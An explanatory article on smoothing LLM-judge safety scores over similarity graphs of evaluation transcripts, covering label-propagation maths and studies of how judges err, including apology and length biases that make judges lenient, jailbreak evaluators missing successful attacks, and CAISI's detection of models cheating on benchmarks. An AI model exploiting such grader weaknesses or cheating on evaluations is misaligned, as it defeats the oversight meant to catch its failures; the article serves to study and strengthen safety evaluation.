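# Smoothing LLM-judge safety scores over similarity graphs: consistency and the risk of hiding real differences

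## What is score smoothing, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Score smoothing is a statistical method for making the grades in AI safety evaluations more consistent. In these evaluations, developers put a language model through many test conversations, often thousands, and a second language model grades the record of each one for danger. Nearly identical records sometimes get different grades for no good reason. Smoothing replaces each grade with a compromise between it and the grades of the most similar records. The technique comes from semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

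Suppose a team runs the same test ten times on one model. In the test, a user asks an assistant with access to a company's server to free some disk space. The assistant deletes temporary files and reports back, and the ten records are almost word for word the same. The grading model rates nine of them safe and one unsafe. Either the grader made a mistake on the tenth record, or the tenth run differs in a way that matters, as it might if it contained one extra command that deletes an audit log. Smoothing moves the tenth grade towards the other nine, on the assumption that a grading mistake is more likely.

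Overruling a lone flag makes sense only if the flag is more likely to be a grading error than a real failure. That depends on how often the grader flags harmless runs and how often the model misbehaves. If the grader catches every real failure but also flags 5% of harmless runs, and the model fails in 1% of runs, then 10,000 runs produce 100 correct flags and 495 false ones. A flag is then about five times as likely to be an error as a real failure. If the grader instead flags only 0.1% of harmless runs and the model fails in 5% of runs, the same number of runs produces 500 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so overruling a lone flag would nearly always be wrong.

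Real systems differ in whether an odd score is more likely to be a grader's mistake or a real difference. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of the flags from automated graders at MagicSchool, a set of AI tools for schools, pointed to a real failure before the company reworked the graders. That suggests a mistake is more likely, but these graders were reading everyday classroom traffic, where real failures are scarce. Safety testers write prompts to provoke failures, so a larger share of their flags should be real. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran each of 50 scenarios five times using *Bloom*, a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour. The runs mostly agreed when a scenario's average score was very high or very low. Scenarios with middling averages varied a lot and "can tip either way", so an odd score there may well reflect a real difference.

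### How a judge turns a transcript into a score

The grading model, called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted or trained to score another model's output against a rubric, a written list of what counts as bad and how bad. It reads a transcript, the full record of one evaluation run, including the prompts, the replies and any tool calls (commands the tested model issues to other software).

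*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a working judge that looks for cases where models cheated on CAISI's benchmarks. The judge receives a single prompt containing a rubric, the transcript and background on the task, such as the intended solution. The rubric lists known ways of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. For each kind of cheating it finds, the judge returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. Three different models judge every transcript, and CAISI reports the cases where their average confidence is at least 5.

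Petri, an open-source auditing tool, works in much the same way but tests more broadly. An auditor model plays the user and steers the conversation with the target, which is the model under test, and a judge scores the result. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool ships with more than 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, and the judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10. Running every scenario five times therefore yields at least 850 transcripts and 32,300 scores. Nobody will check all of those by hand, which is why Petri uses a judge and also why the judge's mistakes go unnoticed.

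According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety evaluations inform decisions including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. When the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

In the simplest set-up, the judge gives each transcript one score from 0 to 10, called the raw score, where higher means more dangerous. A transcript counts as unsafe when its score reaches the alarm threshold, here 5. Real tools use different scales and thresholds. Gupta and colleagues count transcripts that score 7 or more out of 10. SimpleAudit, a tool that Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) describe in *When No Benchmark Exists*, uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 marks the worst failures.

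### Why evaluations are full of near-duplicates

Near-duplicates are transcripts that are very close under a chosen similarity measure, whether or not they deserve the same score. Evaluations produce many of them, mostly by design.

Repeated runs are the most obvious source. A language model's replies are partly random, so one run is weak evidence of what the model tends to do. Gautam and colleagues run every configuration ten times. For safe models, the score from a single run typically differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than some of the differences between models they wanted to detect. Petri has a setting for the number of repeats, or "epochs", as Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* explains.

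Testers also use templates, writing one prompt and swapping out the details. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, started with 50 queries about automated decisions and advice in regulated industries. They had a language model write five versions of each with different names, places and currencies, bringing the total to 300. *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs' guide to a version of Bloom that runs on Petri, describes a ready-made variation called "noise", which changes an inconsequential detail, such as the name of a user or tool. A model that behaves differently after the change has a stability problem.

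Paraphrasing is a larger change, because it keeps only the meaning of an answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had each of their 300 answers rewritten in ten ways, for example more formally, at greater length or with the verdict at the end. Judges scored the resulting 3,000 pairs of query and answer, and did not always reach the same verdict on answers that meant the same thing.

Finally, developers put successive versions of a model through the same tests. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two versions answer a prompt in nearly the same words, their transcripts are near-duplicates too. The case for pulling their scores together is much weaker than it is for transcripts that differ only in a username, because the comparison is supposed to find small differences between the old model and the new one.

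### The similarity graph, in words

Smoothing scores first requires a record of which transcripts resemble each other. A similarity graph is a network whose nodes are transcripts and whose weighted links join similar ones, with heavier links for closer matches. A common way to build one is to run each transcript through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, and link transcripts whose numbers are close together. In *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006) describe two standard rules for the links. One links each item to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, and the other links every pair of items, with weights that decrease as distance grows.

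Label propagation is a family of methods that spread labels or scores along those links. In the version most relevant here, each transcript's score becomes a weighted average of its own raw score and its neighbours' current scores. All the scores update at once, and the update repeats until they settle at their smoothed values. Because of the repetition, a score also affects transcripts several links away.

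The smoothing strength, written λ, sets how much weight agreement with neighbours gets relative to staying close to the judge's own score. At λ = 0, the scores don't change. As λ grows, the scores in a connected group move closer together, approaching a single shared value in the limit. The tenth run from the opening example is an outlier, a transcript whose raw score differs sharply from those of its neighbours, whether or not that score is correct. If its raw score is 8 and the other nine runs have 2, its smoothed score falls between the two, and a moderate λ is enough to bring it below 5, so it no longer triggers the alarm.

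Score smoothing is similar to the averaging that existing tools do. By default, Petri reduces the repeats of a scenario to their mean, which is what smoothing at unlimited strength would do to a group of repeats. Users concerned about a single bad run can choose the maximum instead. SimpleAudit also reports a mean, but Gautam and colleagues publish the rate of critical failures next to it because a good mean can hide them. A similarity graph can also connect transcripts that nobody had set up as repeats of one another.

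Smoothing also differs from CAISI's averaging, which combines the scores that three judges give the same transcript. That average cannot blur a difference between two transcripts because it uses scores from only one. Smoothing adjusts a transcript's score using the scores of other transcripts, so its accuracy depends on whether those transcripts deserve similar scores.

### Filling in, correcting and spreading

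People can use a similarity graph for three different jobs, and the risks are not the same.

Propagation was originally used to fill in missing labels. A few items have known labels, and propagation estimates the rest from their neighbours. In a safety evaluation this would save money, because a team with 10,000 transcripts could have the judge read 1,000 of them and let the graph estimate scores for the other 9,000. But if an unread transcript is dangerous and its neighbours are harmless, it gets a harmless score, and there is no raw score to check it against.

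In the opening example, smoothing corrects existing scores, since every transcript already has a raw score. Bengio and colleagues recommend letting the algorithm change given labels when they may be wrong. They add that this could help even when every label is right, for instance when a positive example comes from a region full of negative ones. That makes sense when training a classifier for future cases, where losing one odd example does little harm, but in a safety evaluation that example may be the only important result.

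A later method of this type corrects labels selectively instead of using plain averaging. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) trains a neural network on a graph whose nodes a language model has labelled. When the network's prediction differs from a label, the method overwrites the label only if the neighbouring nodes give enough support, and it requires more support in regions where the language model has been reliable. This step raised overall accuracy in nine of ten settings, although only 56.8% of the corrections across all ten gave the right class.

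The third use of smoothing is to spread a few human labels across the graph. Experts check the scores of some transcripts, and smoothing spreads those scores to neighbouring transcripts. The checked transcripts are called anchors if smoothing holds their scores fixed. The method in *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020) combines anchors with correction. It starts with a simple model's predictions, resets the items with known labels to their true values, and then smooths everything else around them.

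Anchors are only as reliable as the human labels behind them. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software automatically removes matching copies. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, examined a case in which a cartoon about police violence in Colombia was added to a bank by mistake and then removed across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Matching copies of an image is cruder than averaging scores over a graph, but both can turn one wrong human label into many wrong decisions that are consistent with each other.

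### Random and shared error

How well smoothing can correct the judge's errors depends on how those errors are distributed. Random errors vary independently from one near-duplicate or repeat to the next. Suppose the assistant did nothing wrong in any of the ten disk-space runs, but in one of them the judge mistook the deletion of a temporary file for the destruction of evidence and gave a 7. On a second reading, it would probably have given a 2. The other nine scores are therefore evidence of what the tenth should have been. When errors are independent and similar in size, the average of ten scores has a typical error about a third as large as that of a single score.

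A shared error is a mistake that the judge makes in the same direction across a group of similar transcripts. Suppose an assistant deleted the audit log in all ten runs and ended each with a long, orderly report that mentioned "old logs" in passing. A judge that favours long, orderly reports would give every run a 2 where a careful human would give an 8. Averaging neighbouring scores would not correct this error, because they would all be 2. If the judge took the deletion into account in one run and gave it an 8, smoothing would pull that correct score towards the nine incorrect ones.

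*LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites studies in which judges preferred longer outputs and gave higher grades to models from their own family. Near-duplicates tend to share length, style and often the model that wrote them, so such a bias will usually affect a whole neighbourhood of the similarity graph at once.

Smoothing makes neighbouring scores agree more whether or not they were right to begin with, so greater consistency does not prove greater accuracy. Similarly, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made five judges agree more with one another but no more with humans.

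### What evidence there is

No published study appears to have tested label propagation on an LLM judge's safety scores. The closest work is in education. *Exploring LLM-based Student Simulation for Metacognitive Cultivation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score how faithfully simulated students kept to their assigned profiles, then spread the scores over a graph of similar profiles. For the students' behaviour, the average gap from experts' scores fell from 1.69 points to 0.85. This is a large gain, but an unconvincing simulated student is much less serious than a safety failure, and the average gap reveals little about the rare cases that a safety team most needs to catch.

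The remaining evidence has to come from related fields. Research on LLM judges can show what their errors look like, including how much of the error is random, but it rarely involves a graph. Work on label propagation with other kinds of noisy labels shows how often using neighbours' labels corrects a mistake, usually on tasks where all errors are equally serious. Content moderation has applied human verdicts to near-copies of the reviewed content at very large scale, but an image and its copy are far more alike than two runs of an agent with access to a server.

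## How do LLM judges err on near-identical transcripts?

The most direct evidence comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study of regulated advice and automated decisions. They had a model rewrite each of 300 answers in ten ways. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about every version, including whether the answer was safe. The researchers then measured how often each judge's verdicts on versions of the same answer matched.

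On the safety question, the verdicts matched between 78% and 99% of the time. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches that would arise by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. A common minimum is 0.8, and every judge scored well below that.

| Judge | Matching safety verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
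| GPT-4o Mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest alpha and the second-lowest raw agreement, so the two measures clearly capture different things.

### How alpha differs from raw agreement

Alpha compares two rates of disagreement:

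α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

For yes-or-no verdicts, Dₒ is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same item that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ among random pairs drawn from all the verdicts. When nearly every verdict is "safe", random pairs nearly always match, so Dₑ is tiny and even a small Dₒ can reduce alpha to zero.

Suppose a judge reads ten versions each of 100 answers and calls 10 of the 1,000 versions unsafe. Two verdicts picked at random would then differ about 2% of the time. If all ten unsafe verdicts are on versions of one answer, verdicts on the same answer never differ, and alpha is 1. If they are on ten different answers, about 2% of same-answer pairs differ, so raw agreement is about 98%, but alpha is roughly 0. Each of those ten answers has one unsafe verdict and nine safe ones, and strong smoothing would remove all ten unsafe verdicts.

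GPT-4o Mini and Command A look much like the second case. Gemma 3 had almost the same raw agreement, but it tended to flag the same answers as unsafe repeatedly, so most of its flags would have had flagged neighbours.

Alpha becomes unstable when one verdict is very rare. GPT-4o Mini's two figures imply that it called only about 20 of 3,000 versions unsafe, so changing a few verdicts would have changed its alpha a lot. When the researchers tested translations into five languages, GPT-4o Mini gave every answer about regulated advice the same safety verdict, which makes Dₑ zero and alpha undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report both measures for this reason.

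Raw agreement with a human is just as misleading. In a small pilot, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that a judge matched the author's safety-risk labels on 72% of 54 items but missed all 11 items labeled risky. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have matched 80% of the labels.

### Which changed verdicts were errors?

Some of the changed verdicts in the rewriting study may have been right. The rewrites were meant to include one version with a stronger endorsement, one with a more cautious endorsement and one cut to a sentence or two. The rubric listed advice in regulated fields among the things that can make an answer unsafe, so a firm recommendation to approve a loan could reasonably get a different verdict from one that hedges about limited information. The study had no full set of human labels, so it can't separate these cases from mistakes.

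The judges also ran at their default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Some verdicts might therefore have changed if the judges had scored the same text again.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a case from the translation test in which a model predicted a loan applicant's credit score in a single sentence, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the English answer safe but called its Hindi translation unsafe, on the grounds that it was too definite for a regulated field. A human annotator agreed with the "unsafe" verdict, so smoothing the two scores toward each other would have weakened the correct one. More generally, the researchers found this judge better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing that something was missing.

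How much a judge's verdicts vary also depends on the question it is asked and the subject of the request. When judges were asked whether the model had refused outright, alpha across the rewrites was between 0.63 and 0.82. This was higher than for safety with every judge except Claude Haiku 4.5, for which the two were about equal. A refusal is usually visible in the wording, whereas judging safety takes interpretation. Across translations, safety verdicts on requests about violence, self-harm and crime had alphas of 0.37 to 0.80, and most judges were much more consistent on these requests than on regulated advice. The right amount of smoothing for one part of an evaluation may therefore be wrong for another.

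### Scoring the same text again

Random error is easiest to see when the text doesn't change. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three judges score every item three times with the same prompt and settings. The tasks concerned text quality, not safety. On judging whether a summary was faithful to its article, alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

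Despite this much random variation, taking a majority vote of three readings reduced errors only slightly. On the summaries, a single reading by Qwen3 was wrong 20.6% of the time (averaging its error rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries), and the vote was wrong 19.4% of the time. If each reading had an independent 20.6% chance of being wrong, the vote would have been wrong only about 11% of the time. So most of Qwen3's errors were not random slips that another reading would correct. The other two judges improved by a little over two percentage points, which also left most of their errors in place.

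Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off random sampling, which made each judge give the same answer every time. Accuracy was slightly lower than in the average single run with sampling, and clearly lower than with the majority vote.

Safety judges seem more consistent at low temperature. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer, with the temperature at zero. On a rerun, each judge changed between 0% and 5.7% of its choices. This is partly because the software processes requests in batches, which introduces tiny numerical differences. These can change a choice only when the two answers were nearly tied. By the same logic, a judge that scores single transcripts should be least consistent on borderline ones.

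An LLM judge that is unsure about a transcript can give near-identical versions of it very different scores. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators on 1,040 responses to jailbreak attempts, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals. One evaluator scored from 0 to 10, and its scores clustered at the two ends. Such a judge could give a borderline transcript a 0 on one reading and a 10 on the next, so the size of the gap between neighbours' scores is a poor guide to whether the outlying score is a mistake.

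### Errors that similar transcripts share

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested for shared errors by adding phrases that should make no difference to safety. In one test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology and a refusal, then gave exactly the same content. The correct verdict is a tie. Most judges favored the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time, so the copy's wins exceeded its losses by nearly 98% of all comparisons. Command R favored the original by 49% on the same measure, and the apology made little difference to Command R Plus's verdicts.

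The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models and the researchers added the apology to one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. A model that habitually apologises before it complies would do so in every repeat of a test, so the judge would be too lenient each time, and smoothing can't correct an error that all the repeats share.

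Making answers longer while keeping their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, a much smaller effect than the research on length bias would suggest. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in earlier studies could also differ in quality, so some of the apparent bias may have been a preference for better answers.

Different types of judge also tend to make different errors. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a classifier trained to detect harmful responses with three small general-purpose models prompted to do the same job. On 596 human-labeled responses, the classifier caught nearly all the harmful ones but also flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The prompted models flagged fewer harmless responses but missed far more harmful ones. One missed about a third of the harmful responses, and another missed nearly all of them.

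*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found a similar split among seven safety judges, whose agreement was only about 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. Judges that mainly assess whether the model complied with the request differed systematically from those that check the response against a list of harmful categories.

A team can't look up which way its judge errs, because a judge that rarely misses harm in one evaluation may miss almost half of it in another. Gao's classifier comes from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the 596 responses are the ones HarmBench's makers used to validate it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a HarmBench classifier judged different responses and missed 21 of the 48 attacks that succeeded.

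### An audit with 6,642 human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 100 HarmBench requests, both in plain form and using four attack methods. A first judge scored the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of the outputs it had flagged as harmful. The researchers gave four other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and these judges did little better than chance.

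The first judge had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the sample, so these cases were unusually hard, and accuracy in an ordinary evaluation should be higher. People also did not label any outputs that the first judge had rated safe, so the audit provides evidence about false alarms but very little about missed harm.

The paper also describes its data inconsistently. It gives 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, because the counts add up correctly and the paper reports that outputs become rarer as the human harm rating rises. If so, only about 22% of the first judge's flags were correct.

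Schwinn and colleagues found that their judges' errors overlapped heavily. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong, whereas it would have stayed the same if the judges erred independently. For some of the harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results with a panel of three judges chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions, although the panel was still sensitive to apologies.

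One finding in the audit supports the intuition behind smoothing. Evaluators often count an attack as successful once a judge flags a single output, but Schwinn and colleagues found that results are more reliable when evaluators collect several flagged outputs for each harmful request. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten flags is correct is over 90%. A flag with flagged neighbours is therefore better evidence of a problem somewhere in the group than a flag on its own.

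This argument fails for the requests that judges get wrong every time, since ten flags are then no stronger evidence than one. Even where it works, it shows only that at least one of the ten outputs is probably harmful. The other nine might be fine, so the argument doesn't justify raising all ten scores.

### Disputed responses are often the dangerous ones

Even if only 22% of flags are correct, the results in *What Counts as Attack Success?* suggest that it would be a mistake to dismiss a flag just because other evidence contradicts it. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labelled as real successes.

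About a third of the disputed responses were harmful, compared with under 5% of all responses. A team that assumed every dispute was a false alarm would usually be right, but it would dismiss four-fifths of the successful attacks. This can easily happen in practice. *Do Encoders Suffice?*, for example, discarded every response that between one and four of its seven judges had called harmful, in order to get cleaner data.

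These disagreements were between different evaluators reading the same response, so the share of real failures among a single judge's outliers could be higher or lower. But the likely reason for the pattern also applies to a single judge. Clear refusals are easy to score, so disagreement tends to occur where a response contains something at least potentially harmful.

### Errors that cluster

A judge's average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of similar items. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* examined this with research papers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had labeled by topic. For papers on databases, 64.7% of its labels were correct, but accuracy ranged from 21.6% to 81.0% across clusters of similar papers.

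Smoothing would have helped in the first cluster, where a mislabelled paper usually had correctly labelled neighbours. In the second, nearly four in five labels were wrong, so smoothing would often have replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The average of 64.7% doesn't show this difference, so it would be a bad basis for choosing one smoothing strength for the whole graph.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and sorting papers is very different from judging safety. With the newer GPT-5.4 Mini, the labels on this collection were close to clean, but errors remained uneven across clusters in two of the other four collections. Better annotators seem to reduce the problem without always removing it.

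The paper's method estimates where labels are reliable by checking how often neighbours have the same label. It needs no human labels, which makes it attractive for large evaluations. The paper acknowledges that the method overestimates reliability where neighbours share a mistake. A safety team that used agreement between neighbours to decide where to trust its judge would likewise trust it too much where it makes the same mistake on similar transcripts.

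### How much error can averaging remove?

Suppose that n near-duplicates deserve the same score. The judge's error on each has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. When ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when ρ is 1 the judge makes the same error on every transcript in the group. The variance of the average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The variance of the sum of the n errors is made up of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, which simplifies to the formula above. As the group of transcripts grows, the term containing n shrinks, but ρσ² stays the same.

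Here are the resulting standard deviations for σ = 2 on the scale from 0 to 10:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 1 transcript | 10 transcripts | 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.90 |

If a judge's errors on near-identical transcripts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten scores reduces the typical error by only about a quarter. Those ten scores carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Averaging a hundred scores instead of ten barely helps.

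The difference between independent and correlated errors matters most near the alarm threshold. If ten dangerous transcripts all deserve a 7 and the errors are normally distributed, a single raw score would fall below the threshold of 5 about 16% of the time. The average of all ten would fall below 5 in fewer than one in a thousand groups if the errors were independent, but in about one in eleven if their correlation were ρ = 0.5. When that happens, full smoothing clears all ten transcripts.

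None of these studies measured ρ for near-duplicate safety transcripts. Repeated scoring alone can't reveal it, because a consistent error looks the same as a consistently correct score. Estimating ρ requires human scores for several transcripts per group, across enough groups to show whether the judge's errors are correlated within them. The correlation is probably highest between the closest matches, since they share the most phrases and behaviors that could mislead a judge, and a similarity graph links these pairs most strongly.

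### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges were mostly very consistent. Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, changed only 0.1% of its choices on a rerun. Yet the 11 judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators only 62% to 71% of the time.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows the same gap more starkly, though for answer quality and with two small, older judges. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340.

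Vague human standards can't explain this, because the nine people agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The two judges correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with the people, and both scored too generously. Stronger judges would probably track human scores better, and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. Still, Llama 3 8B shows that a judge can be consistent and inaccurate, since its repeated scores for an answer typically varied by about 0.3 points while its average distance from the human score was 27.7 points. Averaging more of its scores would have removed almost none of that error.

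## How does label propagation change the scores?

The original form of label propagation, which fills in missing labels, comes from a 2002 technical report by Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani, *Learning from Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Label Propagation*. In Bodó and Csató's (2015) summary, each item takes a weighted average of its neighbours' labels, the program resets the known labels to their original values, and these steps repeat until the labels stop changing.

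*Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) treats label propagation as a minimisation problem, in which labels should differ as little as possible across links while the known labels stay fixed. In the solution, each unlabelled item's label is the weighted average of its neighbours' labels. *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning* (2020) notes that the method makes no allowance for unreliable labels. A known label that is wrong therefore stays wrong and distorts the labels of the items around it.

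The same year, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues described a method in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* that could correct known labels as well as fill in missing ones. In each round, an item's new value combines a contribution from its neighbours with a share of its starting value, so a label that disagrees with all its neighbours can change. They also suggested starting from a trained classifier's output instead of human labels. On an artificial dataset shaped like two interlocking crescents, smoothing corrected the points that the classifier had got wrong.

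The version closest to correcting a judge's scores comes from fairness research. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) starts with a finished model's outputs and a graph of people whom the model ought to treat alike. In the paper's illustration, a model shows a programming job advert to two candidates but not to a third with similar experience, and after smoothing she is shown it too. A link in that graph means that two people deserve the same treatment, whereas a link between two transcripts usually means only that their texts are alike. *Cross-Utterance ASR Rescoring with Graph-Based Label Propagation* (Tankasala, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to a speech recogniser's own confidence scores, without any human-checked labels.

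Label propagation is also the name of a different algorithm, which Raghavan, Albert and Kumara (2007) use to find communities in networks in *Near linear time algorithm to detect community structures in large-scale networks*. Every node starts with a unique label and repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours. Nodes that end up with the same label form a community. The labels are only names, and the calculation doesn't use the judge's scores. This algorithm could group transcripts but can't smooth their scores, so it matters which of the two a software package provides.

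### The objective

Let yᵢ be the raw score of transcript i and fᵢ its smoothed score. The weight matrix W has a row and a column for every transcript. Its entry wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between transcripts i and j, or 0 if they have no link. A transcript's degree, dᵢ, is the total weight of its links. The degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The graph Laplacian is the difference between the two matrices:

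L = D − W

Multiplying L by the list of scores f gives, for each transcript, the weighted sum of the gaps between its score and its neighbours' scores:

(Lf)ᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

This is zero when a transcript's score equals the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Petersen and colleagues choose the smoothed scores that minimise

‖f − y‖² + λ fᵀLf

The first term is the sum of (fᵢ − yᵢ)² over all transcripts, which is the cost of departing from the judge's scores. The second is the cost of disagreement between neighbours, because

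fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

The ½ is there because the sum counts every link twice, once from each end.

Because the gaps are squared, a gap of 6 points between two neighbours adds as much to the penalty as nine gaps of 2 points. Smoothing therefore acts most strongly on a score that is far from all the scores around it. The penalty is the same whether the judge made a mistake or the transcript really is different.

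### Solving for the smoothed scores

At the minimum, the derivative of the objective with respect to f is zero:

2(f − y) + 2λLf = 0

(I + λL)f = y

f = (I + λL)⁻¹y

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of scores unchanged. The penalty for disagreement is never negative, so the objective is bowl-shaped and has exactly one lowest point. The same original scores, graph and λ therefore produce the same smoothed scores.

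The matrix (I + λL)⁻¹ depends only on the graph and λ. Bengio and colleagues point out that, in a closely related formula, the graph alone determines how labels spread. A team can therefore calculate how much each raw score will count towards each smoothed score before the judge reads any transcripts. These shares are never negative and add up to 1, so a smoothed score can't fall outside the range of the raw scores in its connected group. Without anchors, the average score of each connected group also stays the same.

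For large collections it is easier to update one transcript at a time. Written out for transcript i, the condition for the minimum is

(fᵢ − yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) = 0

and solving for fᵢ gives

fᵢ = (yᵢ + λ Σⱼ wᵢⱼfⱼ) / (1 + λdᵢ)

This is the weighted average described earlier, with a weight of 1 for the transcript's own raw score and λwᵢⱼ for each neighbour's current score. Repeated updates always converge because the total weight, 1 + λdᵢ, is larger than the neighbours' combined weight, λdᵢ. This follows from the theorem that Bengio and colleagues use for their own update. The full matrix for 10,000 transcripts has 100 million entries, but the update uses only the links that exist.

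The result can also be interpreted as a random walk, as Zhu and colleagues did for fixed labels and then for scores from an outside classifier. A walk starts at transcript i and stops there with probability 1/(1 + λdᵢ). Otherwise it follows a link, choosing heavier links more often, and the same rule applies at the next transcript. The smoothed score of transcript i is the average, over many walks, of the raw score where each walk stops. If λ is 0.4 and every transcript has ten links of weight 1, a walk has a one in five chance of stopping at each transcript and makes four moves on average.

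### A group of near-duplicates

Suppose that n transcripts all link to one another with a weight of 1 and to nothing else. Each has a degree of n − 1, so the update formula gives

(1 + λ(n − 1))fᵢ = yᵢ + λ × (sum of the other smoothed scores)

Adding λfᵢ to both sides completes the sum on the right:

(1 + λn)fᵢ = yᵢ + λ × (sum of all n smoothed scores)

Smoothing doesn't change the total, so that sum equals nm, where m is the mean of the raw scores. Rearranging gives

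fᵢ = m + (yᵢ − m) / (1 + λn)

In words, the smoothed score is the group mean plus the raw score's distance from that mean, divided by 1 + λn.

If five transcripts have raw scores of 2, 4, 3, 6 and 5, and λ is 0.4, the mean is 4 and the divisor is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3. Smoothing therefore leaves each score a third as far from 4 as it was, which gives 3.33, 4, 3.67, 4.67 and 4.33. This moves the two scores that had reached the alarm threshold of 5 below it.

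The smoothed scores are the best compromise because they minimize the objective, the sum of a fidelity penalty and a disagreement penalty. The raw scores have a fidelity penalty of 0 but a disagreement penalty of 20. Setting all five scores to 4 removes the disagreement penalty but raises the fidelity penalty to 10. The smoothed scores have a fidelity penalty of about 4.4 and a disagreement penalty of about 2.2, for a total of about 6.7.

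Repeating the update from the raw scores quickly reaches the same answer. The 6 becomes 4.46, then 4.70, 4.66 and 4.67. Its own raw score has 47% of the weight in the final smoothed score, and each of the other four raw scores has 13%.

No score in such a group can cross the group's mean, so smoothing can only remove alarms when the mean is below 5 and only add them when it is above 5. In the example, the raw score of 5 no longer triggers an alarm at any λ above zero, while the 6 still triggers one up to λ = 0.2.

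The divisor contains λ multiplied by n, so larger groups get stronger smoothing. With 50 transcripts and the same λ of 0.4, the divisor is 21, and a transcript that scored 6 points above the mean would end up 0.29 above it. A team that raises its number of repeats from 5 to 50 makes the smoothing seven times as strong without changing λ.

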